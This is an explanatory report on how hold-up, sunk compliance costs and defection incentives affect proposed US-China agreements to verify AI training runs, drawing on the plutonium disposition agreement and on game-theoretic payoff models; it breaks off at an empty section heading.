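# Commitment and defection in two-party AI safety verification agreements

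## What a two-party AI verification arrangement involves

In a two-party AI verification agreement, two rivals promise to limit or disclose dangerous AI work and let each other check that they do. In most proposals the rivals are states, usually the United States and China. In early December 2026 the two governments had no such agreement, only a dialogue, a channel for discussing AI incidents and some spoken understandings. Research on verification between them therefore relies largely on proposed designs.

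In all of those designs, the side being checked spends money and time and gives up secrets, and it cannot recover much of that if the other side later withdraws. It is easier to discuss whether the other side can exploit this, and what a drafter can do about it, using a single agreement as an example.

*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article by Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is allowed only if its owner has declared it and lets the other side monitor it.

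### Training runs, chips and thresholds

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. A developer passes a very large body of text, images or other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, known as weights, which the computer gradually changes to improve the outputs. Training the most advanced models, known as frontier models, takes thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months. These processors do huge numbers of multiplications at once and sit in data centres, industrial buildings that need a lot of power, cooling and networking. The training run produces a file of weights that is easy to copy.

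"Compute" is the usual word for the amount of calculation. For a single run it is roughly:

chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds of running

As an illustration, suppose a laboratory trains a model for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run uses about 10^25 operations. If the compute threshold were 10^25 operations, the laboratory would have to declare this run, but not a 20-day run on the same chips, which would use about 7 × 10^24. Daley does not specify a threshold.

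To apply the formula, an inspector also needs to find out how many chips there are, how heavily they were used, for how long, and whether they were used for one job or several. The last item matters because two firms can cheat by splitting a run so that each stays below the threshold. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding an undeclared cluster (a group of linked chips).

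Compute is attractive to monitor because a large training run is fairly visible. It needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is complete. But compute is an unreliable measure of what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and some models gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. Daley accepts both points and describes the compute threshold as a warning indicator that the parties will have to revise. Until they do, a party could follow every rule and still gain the kind of lead that the other side joined the agreement to learn about.

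### How the reference case would work

National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive a narrowly defined part of those records and compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the figures did not match, the secretariat could request managed access, which is a visit with agreed limits on what the visitors may see. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

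Under this agreement, either side may train a model of any size as long as it declares the run and accepts monitoring. Each side gets warning of the other's training runs, which is easier to agree on than restraint because it requires less of both sides.

Even warning appeals to both sides only under three conditions. Both must expect AI development to continue, neither may believe that a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble in response to a surprise must outweigh the benefit of hiding a run. If a large enough lead is decisive, the side behind would welcome monitoring, but the side ahead would have no reason to join. Daley assumes that the conditions hold and says he has not established that they do.

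The two-party form is a simplification as well. Other countries host relevant chips and cloud services, and a working regime would need their cooperation.

### Verification, enforcement and commitment

People often use "verification" for three different things, and an agreement can have any one of them without the others.

Verification in the strict sense means the procedures and tools that let one party check whether the other is following the agreed rules. In the reference case, these are the records, inventories and managed visits. They only provide information. If the secretariat established that a cluster had spent three weeks on an undeclared job, that finding alone would not stop the job.

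Enforcement penalizes a breach. Daley mentions tougher inspections and the suspension of reciprocal market access as possible penalties. Penalties are of little use without verification, because a government would have to impose them on suspicion or not at all. Verification also needs penalties, because otherwise a side that detects a breach can respond only by starting to race too.

Commitment means removing the wish or the ability to breach the agreement. The parties could remove the ability by installing chips whose circuitry blocks any undeclared large run. They could reduce the wish by each putting up something valuable that it would lose by cheating. Agreements need such devices because of what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Inspectors alone cannot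 solve this problem because, as Daley puts it, verification cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

### Three ways to exploit a party that complies

Defection means breaking an agreement, either secretly, while appearing to comply, or openly, by leaving. A party that keeps all its promises can still be harmed by the other side's conduct in three ways, one of which need not involve defection.

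In a hold-up, one party demands better terms by exploiting the other's sunk investment, which is the money, time, capability or secrecy that the other has given up to comply and cannot recover. For example, after China has spent two years fitting its data centres with recording equipment, the United States might threaten to leave the agreement unless China accepts twice as many inspections.

Defection during one-sided performance happens after one party has done its part and before the other has. For example, the United States gives China an inventory of its chips in January in return for a Chinese inventory due in June, and in June China declines to send one.

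Breakout is a rapid move from compliance to the prohibited activity to gain a lead before the other side can respond. For example, a country might comply for three years, then switch its largest cluster to an undeclared training run and finish the model while its rival is still arguing about the evidence.

A good inspection system helps much more in some of these cases than in others. When a hold-up occurs, nobody has broken a rule, and the secretariat would correctly report full compliance. In the example of the missing inventory, Washington can tell without a sensor that nothing has arrived. It needs Beijing to have a reason to deliver, or an order of steps that never leaves one side so exposed. Inspection matters most for breakout, where the important quantity is detection time, the interval between the start of a violation and the moment the other side is confident of it. If the run takes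 ten weeks and detection takes twelve, the other side confirms the violation two weeks after the run has finished. Daley makes the same point about a regime that finds the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, so he asks for monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

More verification is therefore at best a partial answer to the fear of exploitation. It can also add to that fear because, as Daley argues, more inspection tends to expose more secrets, and a refund cannot restore a secret as it can other investments.

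Pairs of AI companies face the same problem as pairs of states, but without a treaty. Suppose two laboratories agree to pause a dangerous kind of training run and let each other's staff confirm it. The laboratory that stops first loses weeks of work and reveals how it organises its research to a competitor, which can then resume training. Companies have no joint secretariat and cannot threaten each other with tariffs or export controls, so their pledges depend mostly on reputation and on what their governments require. Companies would also be involved in agreements between states, because laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of what their governments signed.

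### What the United States and China had in place by December 2026

Official contacts on AI between China and the United States in 2026 began in May, after President Trump's state visit to Beijing. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the results of President Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The one item on AI sets up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", schedules the next exchange for November, and adds a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

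The White House described the same two things in a fact sheet but wrote "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither the Chinese list nor the American terms Berkowitz quotes include a duty to declare, inspections or any other means of checking.

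The incident channel would need some of the same parts as a verification arrangement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A channel of this kind relies on self-reporting, though, and gives neither government the right to investigate an incident the other hasn't reported.

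In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Through such an exchange, each government would learn how the other claims to test its models but would not gain a way to confirm that the tests take place.

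On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The fullest account of the terms, Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, deserves some caution because it is a repost of newspaper copy. According to that account, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and aims to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries.

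The rule broke no agreement, since none covered the subject. It is an export control that Washington adopted unilaterally, and it gives neither country inspection rights. It does illustrate a risk that a drafter would have to address, because a rule like this would change the value of the bargain if China had already opened its data centres in the expectation of steady access to foreign computing. It also shows why the reference case cannot stay strictly bilateral, since some of the computing that matters to the two rivals is in other countries.

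Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. The readout does not mention verification.

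American officials claimed more afterwards. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both claims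 rest on spoken remarks by American officials, and the Chinese sentence about human control is too general to confirm either.

None of these arrangements gives a rival much to exploit, because neither government has yet done much to comply. A government would become exposed if it moved towards something like Daley's case, which few observers expected to happen soon. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan's view is compatible with Daley's doubt about leaders. A government that feels ahead can agree to talks, but may see little reason to let its rival monitor the work that keeps it ahead. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent called the technological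 lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The next chance for a change was the G20 summit near Miami, which *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), a report by the Slovak news agency TASR, dates to 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German preview for investors, cites a South China Morning Post report of 1 December that put AI regulation, trade and Taiwan on the agenda for Trump and Xi. At the start of December, that meeting had not taken place and the "joint guardrails" had no published text.

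## Listing what each side spends and cannot recover

Before joining an agreement like Daley's, a government should know what it would lose if the other side left partway through. The total cost is a poor measure of that loss, because it includes things the government would want anyway as well as things that become worthless when the agreement ends. For each cost, the drafter should therefore ask how much the payer could recover on leaving, whether the item has a use outside the agreement, and whether the rival bears a similar cost.

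### The ledger of compliance costs

The entries below are rough judgements for an agreement of Daley's type. A stricter agreement would change several of them.

| Cost | Recoverable if the agreement ends? | Useful outside the agreement? | Borne equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified chips | The chips, yes; most of the added security hardware, no | Partly, for protecting commercial secrets | No, the side with more chips pays more |
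| Monitoring equipment | Partly | Yes, if domestic law requires similar checks | Roughly in proportion to each side's data centres |
| Idle capacity | The chips return to full use, but the lost months do not | No | Only if both sides have similar clusters |
| Postponed training runs | In part, if the rival waited too | Only if the delay helps safety research | No, the leader risks its lead |
| Disclosed information | No | No | No, the leader has more to reveal |
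| Domestic political capital | No | Rarely | Depends on each country's institutions |

The first row covers hardware such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed secure processor attached to an AI chip that proves or limits how the owner uses the chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals who distrust each other's components could install duplicates, and that the added overhead would be tolerable. As an illustration, they describe a rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. On $10 billion of chips, that would raise spending on security hardware from $500 million to $1 billion. Manufacturers already make security modules for commercial customers, so part of the spending would keep its value. But Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to be too weak for checks between hostile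 states. The extra work of joint design and supervised production has the least use elsewhere.

Monitoring equipment is easier to reuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspections that governments could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras. Most of the other methods it reviews need years of research first, so the parties would pay for them long before getting any benefit. Many of the methods would also help a government regulate its own companies, so a country that wanted such regulation anyway would keep using its records and cameras after its rival had left the agreement.

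Drafters can easily double-count idle capacity, which wastes hardware, and postponed runs, which delay a model. If a $1 billion cluster becomes obsolete in four years and stands idle for six months, its owner loses an eighth of its useful life, or about $125 million, even if the cluster then returns to full use. The owner can avoid much of this loss by giving the chips permitted work. In Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a laboratory at full speed uses half its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A pause would free the first half for the other two uses. Daley's agreement permits large runs under monitoring, so it would idle few chips. The halt to dangerous AI development proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would cause far greater losses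 from both idle capacity and postponed runs.

What a side loses by postponing a run depends on what its rival does. Neither loses ground if both wait, but if only the leader waits, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 12 months in Gan's model. Catching up takes that long because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this share shrinks as the gap closes. Gan fits the model to targets from an AI Futures Project scenario, so these figures are not measurements. Still, the two sides will value a pause differently, because the leader risks losing an advantage while the follower accepts a period in which it cannot catch up.

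The items in the last two rows cannot be priced. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspection reveals. The political capital a government uses up when it overrules its armed forces, companies or legislature to secure an agreement is no easier to measure.

### How hold-up works

Economists worked out the theory of hold-up for firms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) studied investments that are worth more in one relationship than anywhere else. Suppose a supplier's machine earns $100 a day with its present customer and would earn $40 with the next best one. Once the supplier has bought the machine, the customer can push the price down towards $40 without losing the supplier. Economists call the $60 difference a quasi-rent.

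Williamson (1983) asked how trading partners protect themselves against this and compared some of their safeguards to an exchange of hostages, an idea close to collateral. Grossman and Hart (1986) started from the fact that no contract covers every event. When an event isn't covered, the owner of an asset decides what happens to it, so ownership affects who is willing to invest. Hart and Moore (1988) examined contracts that the parties can rewrite after they have invested and learned how things turned out.

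Rewriting matters a great deal for an AI agreement because its compute threshold will need revision, and each revision gives either side a chance to reopen the bargain after the other has invested. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes the same difficulty for software firms that build on a larger company's platform. A permanent cap on the platform's fees would protect these firms, but it would not adjust to later changes in computing costs and risk, and a permanent compute threshold would have a similar fault.

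A stronger party may not need to renegotiate an agreement to reduce its value. *Going Headless?* (2026), which applies Williamson's ideas to specialised AI firms, observes that a dominant partner can leave a revenue split unchanged but make it worth less by changing refund rules or how much traffic it sends. A chip rule like Washington's of November 2026 could similarly reduce the value of a verification agreement without changing its terms.

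Hold-up can prevent a worthwhile agreement. Suppose an agreement creates 100 units of value, but country A must first spend 60 on compliance that it cannot recover. The two countries then bargain over the 100 and split it equally. A receives 50 after spending 60, so it loses 10. A can foresee this loss and refuses to invest, so the two countries forgo an agreement worth 40 after costs.

Now suppose A could recover 30 of the 60 by leaving. It would never accept less than 30, so the two sides are really bargaining over the other 70. A receives 30 plus half of 70, which is 65, and gains 5. A does not have to leave to get this benefit, since being able to leave is enough to improve its terms. With V for the value created, C for A's cost and R for the part A could recover by leaving, A's net gain is:

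(V + R) / 2 − C

In this example A breaks even when R is 20.

Equipment that is useful whether or not the agreement survives helps A more. If 30 of A's spending goes on equipment that is worth 30 to its domestic regulators in either case, A keeps that benefit and also gets half of the full 100, which leaves it with 80 and a net gain of 20. A also gains 20 if the two sides share the spending, since A and B each sink 30 and receive 50.

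The equal split is an assumption, and A would also break even if it could recover nothing but secured 60% of the value. When A can choose how much to invest, though, any share below 100% means it pays for each extra unit of effort in full but gets only part of the benefit. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) cites as an established result that investment is inefficient unless the investor has all the bargaining power. Hold-up may therefore lead both sides to sign an agreement and then spend as little as they can on carrying it out. A country cannot reliably protect itself by concealing what it has spent, either. The same paper finds that underinvestment and delay can occur even when the other side cannot see the investment, because bargainers want a reputation for refusing to budge.

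Laboratory evidence suggests that people are less ruthless than the theory assumes. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares an earlier experiment on people with the same game between AI agents instructed to maximise profit. A seller decides whether to invest in adapting its product to one buyer. Theory predicts no investment without a contract, yet 22 of 53 human pairs invested, while no AI pair did. When the buyer had an option to purchase at $15,000, with no sale otherwise, 50 of 55 human pairs and every AI pair invested. When the parties could renegotiate the option, it still encouraged people to invest, but no AI pair invested.

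It is unclear which group governments resemble more. The arrangement that worked for both groups depended on terms that nobody could renegotiate, and sovereign states find such terms very hard to create.

Six literature searches found no work that applies hold-up theory to AI verification between states, though such work may exist. The closest matches concern secrets. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models an inventor who has to reveal an idea to sell it to a buyer, who can then use what it has learned without paying. As a result, the inventor reveals nothing and no sale takes place. The paper proposes that both sides delegate the exchange to programs running on secure hardware. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also links disclosure to hold-up, because nobody can credibly promise to forget what they have learned. A laboratory that opens its records to a rival is in much the same position as the inventor,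 except that it expects disclosure or restraint in return instead of money.

### Hold-up between states

After making a deal on one issue, a state can demand concessions on another. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, studies what she calls political hold-up, in which a state avoids a productive investment because it would help another state extract political concessions. For example, a country might decline to build a factory that depends on one foreign market if the foreign government could later threaten to close that market over a vote at the United Nations.

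Carnegie sets out the argument in a formal model and tests the model's predictions on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which helps members enforce trade agreements. If fear of political hold-up had been suppressing trade, membership should help most where that fear was greatest. Consistent with this, she finds that the WTO increases trade most between politically dissimilar states, meaning those that differ in power, type of government or alliances. Membership also increases fixed capital investment and trade in contract-intensive goods, which depend heavily on enforceable contracts. Both results fit the explanation, because a partner has most to exploit in those activities.

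This evidence is indirect, since the fear of hold-up is inferred from patterns of trade and investment. It is encouraging for two AI rivals in one respect, because pairs like the United States and China appear to gain most from an institution that limits hold-up. But the WTO has many members with a stake in its rules, while the joint secretariat in Daley's agreement would answer to the same two governments it was meant to restrain.

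### The plutonium disposition agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which in its final form committed each to eliminate 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Simple dilution can't make plutonium harmless, as it can highly enriched uranium. Podvig (2016), in *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?*, explains that the two governments settled mainly on turning the plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and irradiating it in reactors. Each country therefore needed a plant to make the fuel and reactors that could burn it.

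At Russia's request, a 2010 amendment let it use fast-neutron reactors, which suited its existing plans to use more plutonium fuel in its power industry. The United States dropped a second disposal method and relied entirely on mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. Both were to begin disposal in 2018 under international monitoring, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*.

The two countries' costs differed greatly. Tabirian (2016) reports in *U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Deal Collapses Under Weight of MOX Battle* that the head of Russia's state nuclear company said it had built its fuel plant in two and a half years for a little over $200 million. That figure comes from an official with an interest in the matter, and it excludes the reactors. The American plant, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, had an approved construction estimate of $4.8 billion in 2007.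 By 2016 the estimate was $17.2 billion, with completion in 2048, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Russia had no part in those overruns. GAO's *Project Management* (2018) finds that inexperienced project staff had missed early signs of trouble, and puts actual spending at nearly $6 billion when the government cancelled the plant in October 2018.

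Russia did, however, have a veto over the American alternative to the plant. In early 2016 the Obama administration proposed to stop building the plant, mix the plutonium with inert material and bury it. The agreement required Russia's written consent to a new method, and Podvig wrote that the decision made the American programme "hostage to Russia's approval". He expected Moscow to demand major political concessions or to withhold consent while the Americans went on spending. Supporters of the plant in Congress were already citing the difficulty of getting Russian consent as a reason to keep funding it.

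In October 2016 President Putin suspended the agreement instead. His decree cited unfriendly American actions and an American inability to meet the disposal obligations, according to *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. According to Tabirian, Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000, lift all its sanctions on Russia and pay compensation for the damage the sanctions had caused.

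The demands had nothing to do with plutonium, so they look like the political hold-up that Carnegie describes. But they were an odd way to extract concessions. Podvig told Tabirian that he doubted Moscow expected anyone to meet them, and that Russia would have had more leverage if it had stayed in the agreement. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, saw the suspension as retaliation for the collapse of talks on Syria and the general decline in relations. The episode is good evidence that sunk costs and a veto can create an opening for hold-up, but weak evidence that Russia benefited from one.

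Who broke the agreement is also disputed. Dolzikova (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the Russian accusations "accurate but not entirely fair", but Nukewatch carries a report that a 2020 State Department review found neither country in violation. That account is second-hand, and the department was judging its own government.

Russia formally ended its participation with a law of 27 October 2025, which IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) reproduces in translation. The United States had spent billions on a plant for the agreement. According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), however, the agreement never entered into force, because Russia ratified it in 2011 but never officially published the ratification law.

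Russia lost little by leaving. Podvig told Tabirian that its programme would continue much as before, only without international monitoring. The United States was left with an unfinished building and a political dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plant and Plutonium Disposition* records that two administrations proposed ending the project while Congress continued to fund it. South Carolina then sued to stop the closure and won a brief injunction before losing on appeal, according to Meyers in *Court Ends Final Bid to Save MOX Program*. The United States still had to dispose of the 34 tonnes of plutonium, and GAO reports that a 2018 plan to dilute and bury it was estimated to cost $19 billion over three decades.

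The government did find another use for the building. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Pit Production at Savannah River Site; Aiken, South Carolina* announces its conversion into a factory for at least 50 plutonium warhead cores a year. ExchangeMonitor's *Old MOX equipment removed from Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility* (2024) reports that workers first had to strip out the fuel-making equipment and that the conversion could cost up to $25 billion. The money spent on that specialised equipment was lost, while the building, which was recoverable, will now help make weapons. Recoverable assets can therefore be a risk, because what protects their owner against hold-up may be their usefulness for the activity the agreement was meant to limit. A cluster of idle AI chips would pose the same risk.

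### When unrecoverable costs build trust

Unrecoverable spending can also help an agreement by showing that the spender is sincere. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this argument in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his account, a state is often unsure whether its rival wants mutual restraint or a chance to exploit the other side. Promises reveal little, since both kinds of rival would make them. A sacrifice is informative if a sincere state would make it and an exploiter would not. Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions helped persuade Western governments that Moscow's aims had changed.

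Reassurance can work only if at least some rivals prefer restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would too. In that case, verification helps by building confidence, without changing the payoffs. If one side would rather race whatever the other did, a sacrifice by its rival would not change its mind.

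Kydd's argument gives a reason to make costs unrecoverable, whereas the hold-up example gave a reason to make them recoverable. The same example shows how far a drafter can satisfy both. Suppose B does not know whether A is sincere or an exploiter. An exploiter, which places no value on the agreement itself, spends the 60, gains 20 by cheating before B can respond, and leaves with whatever part of the 60 it can recover.

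| Recoverable part of the 60 | Net gain to a sincere A | Net gain to an exploiting A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | −30 |
| 30 | +5 | −10 |
| 50 | +15 | +10 |

When 10 is recoverable, neither kind of A joins. When 30 is recoverable, only a sincere A joins, and the same is true for any amount between 20 and 40. When 50 is recoverable, both kinds join, so B learns nothing from A's spending.

In general, hold-up is the greater danger when the terms stay open after one side has invested, when that side bears most of the cost, or when the rival wants concessions on other subjects. Reassurance matters more when the main obstacle is doubt about motives, the terms are already settled, and each side can see what the other has given up. The plutonium agreement offered little reassurance of this kind. Russia's finished plant was weak evidence of good faith because Russia wanted the plant anyway. America's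 spending was costly enough to count as a signal, but Washington then turned to a cheaper method that Russian officials said was reversible.

The same test applies to AI. Security hardware that a company would buy for its own protection is weak evidence of its government's intentions. Postponing a major training run would be more convincing but would also leave the government more exposed.

The range in which only a sincere country joins depends on how much an exploiter can gain by cheating. In the example, the range disappears once that gain reaches 40. A lasting lead in AI could be worth far more than what a country spends on inspectors, cameras and modified chips, and an exploiter would then pay the full cost of compliance for the chance to cheat.

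## Calculating when breaking the deal pays

In the last example, an exploiter gained a fixed amount by cheating. The drafter of a real agreement would have to estimate that gain, which depends on how much a lead in AI is worth, how likely cheating is to produce one, and how dangerous the resulting race would be. An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's paper on flexHEGs combines these quantities in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

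### The basic model

Two rival powers have an agreement, and each either complies or secretly breaks it, for example by starting an undeclared training run. When the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement as well, and both race without restrictions. Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The other quantities are:

- W, the value of winning the race. If W is 1.5, winning is worth half as much again as mutual compliance.
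- d, the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war between them or the loss of control over an AI system.
- p, the chance that the side that defected first wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

The first defector can expect a payoff of:

W × (1 − d) × p

Defection pays when this exceeds 1. The other side can expect W × (1 − d) × (1 − p).

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets W at 1.5 and d at 0.1. The defector's payoff is then 1.35 × p, so cheating is worthwhile only if p is above 0.74, or odds of about three to one. They think inspections could plausibly keep p below that level. If the victim detects a violation almost at once, the two sides start the race roughly level and p stays near 0.5. Slower detection gives the defector a larger head start and raises p.

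If W is 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56. That is only slightly above even odds, so even a short undetected start could make cheating worthwhile.

At still higher values of W, inspection cannot deter defection. Even with instant detection, p is about 0.5 between equal rivals, so defection pays whenever W × (1 − d) exceeds 2. With d at 0.1, that means W above roughly 2.2. Both sides then expect more from an open race than from mutual compliance, so neither has a reason to sign.

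A sufficiently dangerous race has the opposite effect, because even a defector who was certain to win would do better by complying. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly put the threshold for this at d = 1/W. Setting p to 1 in their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. At W = 1.5 the correct threshold is 0.33, not 0.67, so the published rule understates the agreement's stability. The two formulas agree at W = 2, and above that the published rule overstates it. With W at 4 and d at 0.3, the published rule implies that cooperation is stable whatever p is, but defection is actually the better choice whenever p is above 0.36.

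Neither version of the threshold always holds in practice. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a defector with a large lead could slow down and use some of that lead to make its systems safer, which would lower d and make cheating attractive again.

### How firm the numbers are

Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 as a compromise between two views of what governments value, without measuring what any government wants. If governments valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, W would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much the winner could take. If they cared mainly about keeping what they have, W would be close to 1. The choice matters a great deal because at W = 10, two equal rivals with instant detection would prefer to comply only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 80%.

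The 10% chance of catastrophe is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie doubled this figure because the respondents were allowing for the possibility that countries would coordinate and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers brought on by competition over AI.

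The survey records what researchers thought before the systems of the past three years existed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a higher figure of 15%, but they derive it partly from the same survey and partly from an older one, so it is not an independent update.

The survey's age matters less than it might seem, because the limit on p isn't very sensitive to d in this range. With W at 1.5, the limit is 0.70 when d is 5%, 0.74 when d is 10% and 0.78 when d is 15%. Raising W from 1.5 to 2 changes the limit more than tripling d does. A negotiator would therefore learn more by finding out how much the other government values a lead (W) than by refining the estimate of danger (d). For both, the values that matter are the ones leaders believe, even if those are wrong.

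Another weak assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3, a cheat whose gamble fails still keeps something, and its expected payoff becomes:

(1 − d) × (W × p + 0.3 × (1 − p))

The limit on p then falls from 0.74 to 0.68. If losing instead stays at 0 and catastrophe has a value of −1, the limit rises to 0.81.

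| Assumptions | Cheating pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| W = 1.5, d = 10%, losing and catastrophe both worth 0 | 0.74 |
| The same, but d = 5% | 0.70 |
| The same, but W = 2 | 0.56 |
| The same, but W = 2 and d = 33% | 0.75 |
| The same, but losing worth 0.3 | 0.68 |
| The same, but catastrophe worth −1 | 0.81 |

### When one side complies first

The calculation so far assumes that both sides comply at the same time. When only one side is complying, its actions can change the value of p.

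Suppose B would have a 0.6 chance of winning if it broke the agreement today. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, B's payoff from defecting is 0.81, so it prefers to comply. A then idles its largest cluster, postpones a training run and opens its records, while B's matching steps are not due for six months. If B defected now, it would be racing against a rival that had slowed down and revealed how it works. If this raises B's chance of winning to 0.8, its payoff from defecting rises to 1.08, and it does better by breaking the deal. A's compliance has made the deal unstable, even though B's aims and the quality of the inspections have not changed.

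A also has more to lose from a breach than it did at the start, because its expected payoff in a race has fallen from 0.54 to 0.27.

B can profit from this without breaking any rule. Suppose the two sides can renegotiate and, as in the earlier hold-up example, split the gain from not racing equally. Compliance is worth 2 to the pair and a race is worth 1.35, so they have 0.65 to divide.

| | B could get by racing | A could get by racing | B's share after bargaining | A's share after bargaining |
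|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A complies | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.135 | 0.865 |
| After A complies | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.405 | 0.595 |

A's restraint has worsened the terms it can obtain by 0.27, exactly the amount by which its prospects in a race have worsened. Hold-up and defection therefore have a common source here.

The dangerous burdens of compliance are idle capacity, postponed runs and disclosed information, because they change the relative capability of the two sides. A government that spends $1 billion on cameras and recording equipment is poorer, but its rival is not much closer to winning.

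The model also gives an estimate of how much A can safely do before B responds. If B starts at 0.6 and the limit is 0.74, A can take steps that raise B's chance by up to 0.14. A would have to split anything larger into smaller exchanges. In practice nobody can measure p to two decimal places, so A would want to stay well inside the limit.

Cooperation on safety can weaken an agreement by making defection more attractive. If B has a 0.8 chance of winning a race but thinks the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.84 to it. If A then shares research that reduces the risk to 10%, defecting is worth 1.08. The research would make a race safer for everyone, but it also removes some of the fear that kept B from starting one.

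Political scientists have long discussed a similar worry, which they call relative gains. A state may turn down a profitable deal because the deal would strengthen its partner, who could later use that strength against it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, classes this as a commitment problem. He saw little evidence that such fears had driven the hard bargaining in trade talks between the United States, Europe and Japan. Most of what others had described as relative-gains fears looked to him like ordinary haggling over how to divide the gains. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, where the shift in power could be much larger than any caused by a tariff concession.

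### When one side is already ahead

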